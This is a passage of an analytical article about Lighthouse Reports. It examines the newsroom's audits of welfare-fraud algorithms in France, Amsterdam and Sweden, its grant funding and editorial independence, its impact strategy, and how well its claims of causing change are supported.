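Cnaf began using a new model in January 2026, while the case was under way, and published its code. In *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), it presented the publication as a step towards openness. The decision before the court was made when the previous version was in use, and the plaintiffs were still asking for that version's code in February, according to a filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026). Lighthouse had probably seen that version only with most variables hidden, so its audit of the 2014 model is indirect evidence at best.

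The agency's ethics working group noted a high risk of lawsuits over such models across Europe and said that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid, according to minutes published by Cnaf. In an April 2026 press kit, Cnaf still presented the new model as its way of targeting checks. France's employment agency has also tested a targeting algorithm on 7,000 files and could extend it to more than six million people, according to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026).

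### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam gave the reporters results for different groups, which they had lacked elsewhere. Lighthouse asked the city for its files in early 2023, and it complied immediately. The city was still developing its model, which was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of real problems and avoid bias. The model used only 15 variables, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnic background.

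Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over personal records, so the reporters designed tests that the city ran on its own computers. Lighthouse received only the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that Lighthouse had to trust the city, and that the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports, so the city is unlikely to have invented them.

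One set of results for the original model shows how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Share of applicants | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

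The model was harder on people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch people by the last, because a larger share of the Dutch people it flagged had done nothing to justify the flag. The figures imply that investigators considered about 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the others worth investigating, so the measures could not all be equal for both groups.

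Amsterdam chose the second measure, the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It thought the last measure had more to do with the model's efficiency.

In a trial on old applications, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the opposite for the rest. The gap almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents.

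An imperfect model cannot equalise every measure of fairness across groups when their underlying rates differ, but a more accurate one can reduce several kinds of error at once. Lighthouse slightly overstates the difficulty when it compares reducing bias to whack-a-mole, saying that a reduction on one definition always causes an increase on another.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding real problems than the old process. The reporters thought the city could easily have prevented the extra investigations by raising the cutoff, but they had no simple explanation for why the bias had reversed. In late November 2023 the city shelved the project.

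Caseworkers, the alternative to an algorithm, can be biased too. Amsterdam had found that its staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, but seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch people less often than Dutch people. The original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the staff were, while the corrected version looked fairer than the staff until the pilot. The city could not repeat the comparison during the pilot, because the model had completely replaced the old process. The evidence shows that a city can measure the bias of both before it decides, and that a good result on old applications may not last. It does not show that people are generally fairer than algorithms.

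Lighthouse published the story in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, a year and a half after Amsterdam stopped.

### Sweden, and visas in the Netherlands

Sweden's social insurance agency was far less open. Lighthouse Reports' *Annual Report 2024* calls the agency's fraud prediction system secretive and says that it discriminated against women, migrants and people on low incomes. The agency had deployed the system despite objections from regulators and its own data protection officer. Those objections suggest that the problem was foreseeable.

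Lighthouse published its findings in November 2024 and says that its reporting prompted the official investigation that followed. The agency later shut the system down. Of the four systems, this is the only one shut down after Lighthouse published its audit. Rotterdam and Amsterdam had already stopped using theirs, and Cnaf replaced one model with another.

Lighthouse Reports has also investigated how the Netherlands profiles visa applicants. A Dutch judge cited that work when suspending the rejection of a visa application from a Moroccan woman who wanted to visit her sick husband. The judge also ordered the ministry to disclose how its system works. The ruling was interim and concerned only one person's case, but it could force the release of information that reporters usually struggle to get.

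### How large the subject is

Few of the investigations Lighthouse lists each year are about welfare algorithms. In 2021, one of 12 was, while seven were about migration and borders. The 2024 list has 19 investigations. One covers welfare algorithms in Sweden, and *Automating Distrust* may, judging by its title, also be about algorithms. Roughly eight covered migration, five Afghanistan or Sudan, and two food and farming. In 2025, the Amsterdam investigation was the only one of 13 about welfare.

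The surveillance newsroom as a whole has grown much more, producing six of the 13 investigations in 2025, including Surveillance Secrets and a statistical study of bias in Norwegian courts. Welfare algorithms are a main subject because of the time Lighthouse has given them. It spent two years getting the Rotterdam files and eight months testing Amsterdam's model, and it has investigated such systems in five European countries.

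## Who pays for Lighthouse Reports, and how it pursues change

Lighthouse lives almost entirely on grants. It has no subscribers or advertisers because it runs no news site, and its media partners pay it very little. Even so, its income grew almost fivefold between 2020 and 2025. These figures come from the yearly accounts of Lighthouse Reports:

| Year | Income | Spending | Core team | Full-time employees |
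|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (from 8 March) | €218,184 | €193,192 | not given | 3 |
| 2020 | €517,446 | €435,159 | not given | 3 |
| 2021 | €890,655 | €737,565 | 18 | 2 |
| 2022 | €1,396,394 | €1,290,851 | 22 | 4 |
| 2023 | €2,413,659 | €1,854,435 | 25 | 6 |
| 2024 | €2,055,286 | €1,988,258 | 27 | 4 |
| 2025 | €2,528,248 | €2,435,769 | 31 | 5 |

Lighthouse Reports' *Annual financial report 2020* lists income of €701,349 for that year. At the time, Lighthouse counted donations as income in the year it received them. In its 2021 accounts, it began counting grants in the year it spent the money, and applied the same rule to 2020. This moved €183,903 of unspent grants to later years, which explains the whole difference between the original and restated figures for 2020.

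The rule also makes 2024 look worse than it was. Income fell by 15 percent that year, but the grant money Lighthouse held for future work rose from €584,898 to €1,970,596, according to its 2024 accounts. Adding that increase to the year's income gives about €3.4 million. The same calculation gives about €2.3 million for 2025, so 2024 was probably the better year for fundraising. The income in the table better reflects how much work Lighthouse did.

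### Grants, costs and reserves

Lighthouse Reports says it received €1,461,076 in project grants in 2025, or 58 percent of its income. It also received €695,597 in core grants (28 percent) and €325,373 from the Dutch Postcode Lottery (13 percent). Media partners paid €14,427, and the rest came from contracts and other income.

A project grant pays for work that the donor and Lighthouse have agreed on, often with conditions on reporting and results. A core grant supports the organisation as a whole, so Lighthouse can spend it on rent, bookkeeping or the early weeks of an investigation that no donor has yet agreed to fund. Core grants almost doubled from 2024 to 2025, which gave the editors more freedom to choose subjects.

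In its public-benefit filing for 2025, Lighthouse Reports says that core support is about a third of its revenue. In the accounts, the share is 28 percent, or 40 percent if the lottery money counts as core support. On its website, Lighthouse says that 89 percent of its funding comes from private foundations and 11 percent from other income. The 89 percent figure doesn't match the accounts for 2024 or 2025. In the 2025 accounts, project and core grants make up 85 percent of income without the lottery money and 98 percent with it. The website gives no year, so the figure may be out of date, or Lighthouse may sort its donors differently there.

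In 2025, 70 percent of Lighthouse's spending went to staff. Only five of the 31 people in the core team were employees. The rest were contractors, who together received €1,342,778, more than half of total spending. Relying on contractors makes it easier for Lighthouse to shrink if a large grant ends, but the contractors bear more of the risk. The three directors together cost €285,371. Freelancers outside the core team received €208,726, and spending on project travel almost doubled to €179,415.

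Lighthouse has no endowment, so it keeps a reserve that would let it continue operating if income fell. The target is four to six months of core-team staff costs. At the end of 2025 the reserve was €905,765, enough to cover all staff costs for 6.3 months at that year's rate, slightly more than the target. Lighthouse made its largest addition in 2023, when it had a surplus of €559,224. It put €357,224 of this into the reserve and set aside the other €202,000 for specific future spending, as Lighthouse Reports' *Annual report 2023* shows. Lighthouse had €2.77 million in the bank at the end of 2025, but €1.71 million of that was grant money for future work.

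### Donors and editorial independence

The lottery is the only donor that Lighthouse names in its 2025 accounts. Lighthouse's annual reports show its supporters' logos but not the amounts they gave. In an undated announcement, Lighthouse said that the lottery had given it a three-year grant, without stating the sum, to add specialists to the core team and invest in data science and financial investigation. The announcement refers to work done during the Covid pandemic, so the lottery's payments of €344,401 in 2024 and €325,373 in 2025 may come from a later grant. Another funder, IJ4EU, paid for part of the Frontex investigation.

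It is unclear who paid for the algorithm audits, because the accounts combine all project grants into one total. Some of the lottery's money may have gone to the audits, since they depend on data science, but Lighthouse does not say so.

Lighthouse's main safeguard is a rule that it works only with donors who "do not impose conditions that restrict our journalism". Each newsroom's editors choose the stories. An outside auditor checks the accounts, but it isn't the auditor's job to check whether donors keep out of editorial decisions, so readers have to rely on Lighthouse's word for that.

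A donor could also have influence without breaking the rule. If a foundation pays only for work on migration, Lighthouse will probably do more of it, even if the foundation never sees a story before publication. Core grants weaken this effect, but most of the money still comes as project grants. An organisation that gets a third of its income from one foundation also has a strong reason not to upset it. Apart from the lottery's share, the accounts do not show how much Lighthouse depends on any single donor.

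Lighthouse has itself investigated this kind of influence. In 2025 it reported that money from Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, had turned the Tony Blair Institute into a sales and lobbying operation for Oracle. It would be reasonable to expect Lighthouse to publish how much each of its own large donors gives and for which work. Outsiders could then check its investigations for conflicts of interest, though disclosure would not prove its independence.

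People Lighthouse investigates have also attacked its motives. In its annual report for 2024, Lighthouse wrote that the architect of a deal for a biometric identity system in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had accused it of conspiracy after it reported on the system's rising cost. Because the architect had a stake in the contract, the accusation is weak evidence of bias.

### Why Lighthouse hired campaigners

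Lighthouse's early investigations got a strong reaction, but Howden thought the organisation was "leaving a lot of potential change from the work on the table", FIPP reported. He therefore hired an impact team from campaigning and social movements, deliberately choosing people without a traditional journalism background. The team takes findings to the people who can use them and teaches reporters what it learns about how change happens.

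The team uses an "impact framework", which sorts possible audiences into categories. Reporters consult it when they first frame a question or hypothesis, and must say what they want the work to achieve. Howden said that in his career this step usually came late, because reporters get absorbed in an interesting investigation and forget to think about where it needs to go.

Papagapitos, the impact director, described the next steps in Journalism Directory's *Activate your networks*. Her team agrees on a strategy with each newsroom, then on goals for individual investigations, especially the larger ones. Before publication, it briefs people who will need the information to act. It also works out which other formats might reach those affected, and whether any of them want help publishing opinion articles. After publication, it looks for further coverage and keeps contacting people.

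The framework's main goals are changes in policy or institutions, in how people talk about a subject, and in companies. Each has indicators of progress, such as a lawsuit, a policymaker's request for a briefing or a campaign by another organisation. These indicators are useful for planning, but many measure attention. A radio interview, for example, may or may not help to change a policy.

Lighthouse does much of this work through partners, because Papagapitos thinks a journalism organisation is not always the best one to make TikTok videos or lobby for a policy. For welfare algorithms, she suggested working with Dutch groups that teach people their rights and show them how to request their data from a city. In 2024 Lighthouse showed small farmers and civil servants in Kenya its documentary about a covert campaign to play down the dangers of pesticides.

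Other newsrooms have similar roles. Miriam Wells, the first impact editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, argues that newsrooms should discuss impact "at the very beginning", according to WAN-IFRA's *Why impact reports are now essential to journalism's business model* (2026). Researchers are trying to measure the effects of journalism partly because donors press to know what their money achieves, according to *Understanding journalism impact* (2025). Howden presents Lighthouse's impact work as his own idea, but donor pressure could also have played a part.

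### Syria's Stolen Children

In September 2025, for example, Lighthouse published an investigation into how the Syrian authorities under Bashar al-Assad took hundreds of children from their parents and hid them in orphanages to force the families to cooperate. After the regime fell, Syrian and international reporters built a database of the hidden children from thousands of documents and conversations with hundreds of sources.

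The records showed that the intelligence services had worked systematically with orphanages, including one run by the international charity SOS Children's Villages. The reporters also found that the charity's leaders in Austria had kept silent after whistleblowers warned them years earlier.

Howden writes that the team identified very different audiences for its work. The families were the closest, and the charity's donors were the most distant. The team therefore shared its findings through family WhatsApp groups, in-person meetings, Arabic podcasts and a BBC film.

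According to Lighthouse Reports, the charity's leadership in Austria publicly apologised to the families and acknowledged institutional failings, and the charity opened an internal investigation. Several major donors withdrew funding from SOS Syria, which then scaled down its operations. Families whose children had been taken to orphanages joined together, and the interim government agreed to hear their demands. The database also helped a UN institution that searches for missing people in Syria identify more of the affected children.

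This is Lighthouse's own account, and some of the links between its reporting and these results are stronger than others. The apology was about conduct the reporters had exposed, so the connection is close. The UN institution used something the reporters made, which is direct evidence that they contributed. The families could have organised after the regime fell even without the investigation, although meetings and a shared database probably made it easier.

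The donors' withdrawal is also the hardest result to judge as good or bad. It puts pressure on a charity that kept silent, but a smaller budget could hurt children who still depend on its care. Lighthouse lists the withdrawal among its "impact highlights" without discussing this risk to the children.

### The objection that this is activism

In his foreword to the annual report for 2025, Howden asks when an engagement strategy starts to "resemble activism", and whether activism undermines the neutrality that rigorous findings require. He replies that journalists have avoided saying whom they serve. He says they assume that a strong story will find its audience and that the audience will act, but usually neither happens. In his view, planning how to reach people does not lower standards, and it forces reporters to think harder about what to investigate and with whom.

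Columbia Journalism Review's *The case for media impact* similarly argues that an organisation can put impact at the centre of its mission without engaging in advocacy. It uses the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists as its example.

Howden's reply is convincing on the choice of audience, since telling Syrian families what happened to their children does not make the findings less accurate. It is less convincing on the choice of goal. A team that decides what it wants to change while still framing its hypothesis has a reason to look harder for evidence that supports the change and to give less space to evidence against it. That problem remains even though commercial newsrooms face a similar temptation because they want a dramatic story.

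Lighthouse has some protection against this. Partners' editors can reject a weak claim, and outsiders can check the detailed methods it publishes for its data work. The Amsterdam investigation is a good sign because Lighthouse reported that human caseworkers were biased too, which complicates the case against algorithms.

The choice of indicators is harder to defend. As an example of progress, Papagapitos cited a campaign against Frontex that civil society groups had started partly because of Lighthouse's reporting. Lighthouse's annual report for 2021 lists the campaign, Abolish Frontex, under impact. Journalism can show that an agency took part in pushbacks, but that evidence alone cannot settle the political question of whether to abolish the agency. Lighthouse does not call for abolition itself. It could avoid confusing its journalism with political goals by counting how often people use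 its evidence, whichever policy they support.

### Whether the reporting caused the change

Reporting led to a decision only if the decision would otherwise have come later, taken another form or not happened. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the reporting. Lawyers, campaigners and officials are often working on the same problem, and Lighthouse's strategy of working closely with them makes its own contribution even harder to isolate.

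In the introduction to its annual report for 2024, Lighthouse writes that its investigation into the Congolese identity system "led to" the cancellation of the contract with the French company Idemia. Later in the same report, it says only that the government cancelled the $1.2 billion contract days after publication. The timing suggests that the investigation contributed but doesn't prove it, because the government may already have been unhappy with the rising costs and lack of progress that Lighthouse described.

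Timing is even weaker evidence of Lighthouse's influence when the gap is longer. In 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on spyware executives who had featured in a Lighthouse investigation two years earlier. In 2025 the British High Court ruled that the government had wrongly refused sanctuary to Afghan special forces, months after Lighthouse published on the subject. Lighthouse lists both under impact, but governments and courts have their own evidence. Lighthouse would need to find its work in the sanctions file or the court papers to show that it contributed.

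Some claims have better support. Lighthouse says Norway's court administration credited it with prompting the courts to address systemic discrimination for the first time. It also says Ofcom cited *Ghost in the Network* as key evidence for tighter controls on phone networks. That would explain how Lighthouse's work could have influenced a ban that came before *Surveillance Secrets*. A citation shows that an official used the reporting, but not that the decision depended on it.

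A week after Lighthouse published an investigation into migrants who could not use their qualifications, the education body in Portugal agreed to meet a group of Brazilian teachers for the first time. It then decided to change the rules on their access to jobs and set up a working group that included teachers the reporters had interviewed. Minutes of the meeting, or an official's explanation of why it finally took place, would make this a strong case. Lighthouse could also look for earlier requests from the teachers that the body had turned down.

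The most serious claims are about Sudan, where Lighthouse reported in late 2025 on massacres by both sides in the civil war. It writes that militias allied with the army reduced their violence afterwards, and that Saudi Arabia threatened to withdraw its support unless the army stopped killing civilians. Lighthouse attributes the first claim to unnamed sources in Sudan and gives no source for the second. It may have to protect its sources, but readers cannot check either claim. Comparing the number of attacks before and after publication, both in areas the reporting covered and in areas it did not, would help, though other events in the war could still explain a difference.

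Official change also tends to be slow. GIJN describes three phases of policy impact: individual, deliberative and substantive. Broadly, these are consequences for particular people, then hearings or inquiries, then changes to laws and practices. An annual report can include a hearing long before anyone knows whether it will lead to a change in the law. Annual reports also tend to leave out investigations that had no effect, so readers can't tell from the listed successes how often the approach works.

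Papagapitos makes a more modest claim than those in some of these lists. She told Journalism Directory that Lighthouse does not believe an outcome happens "just because of our work" and aims to contribute alongside others. That claim is easier to support because it requires evidence that someone used the reporting, rather than proof that nothing would have changed without it.
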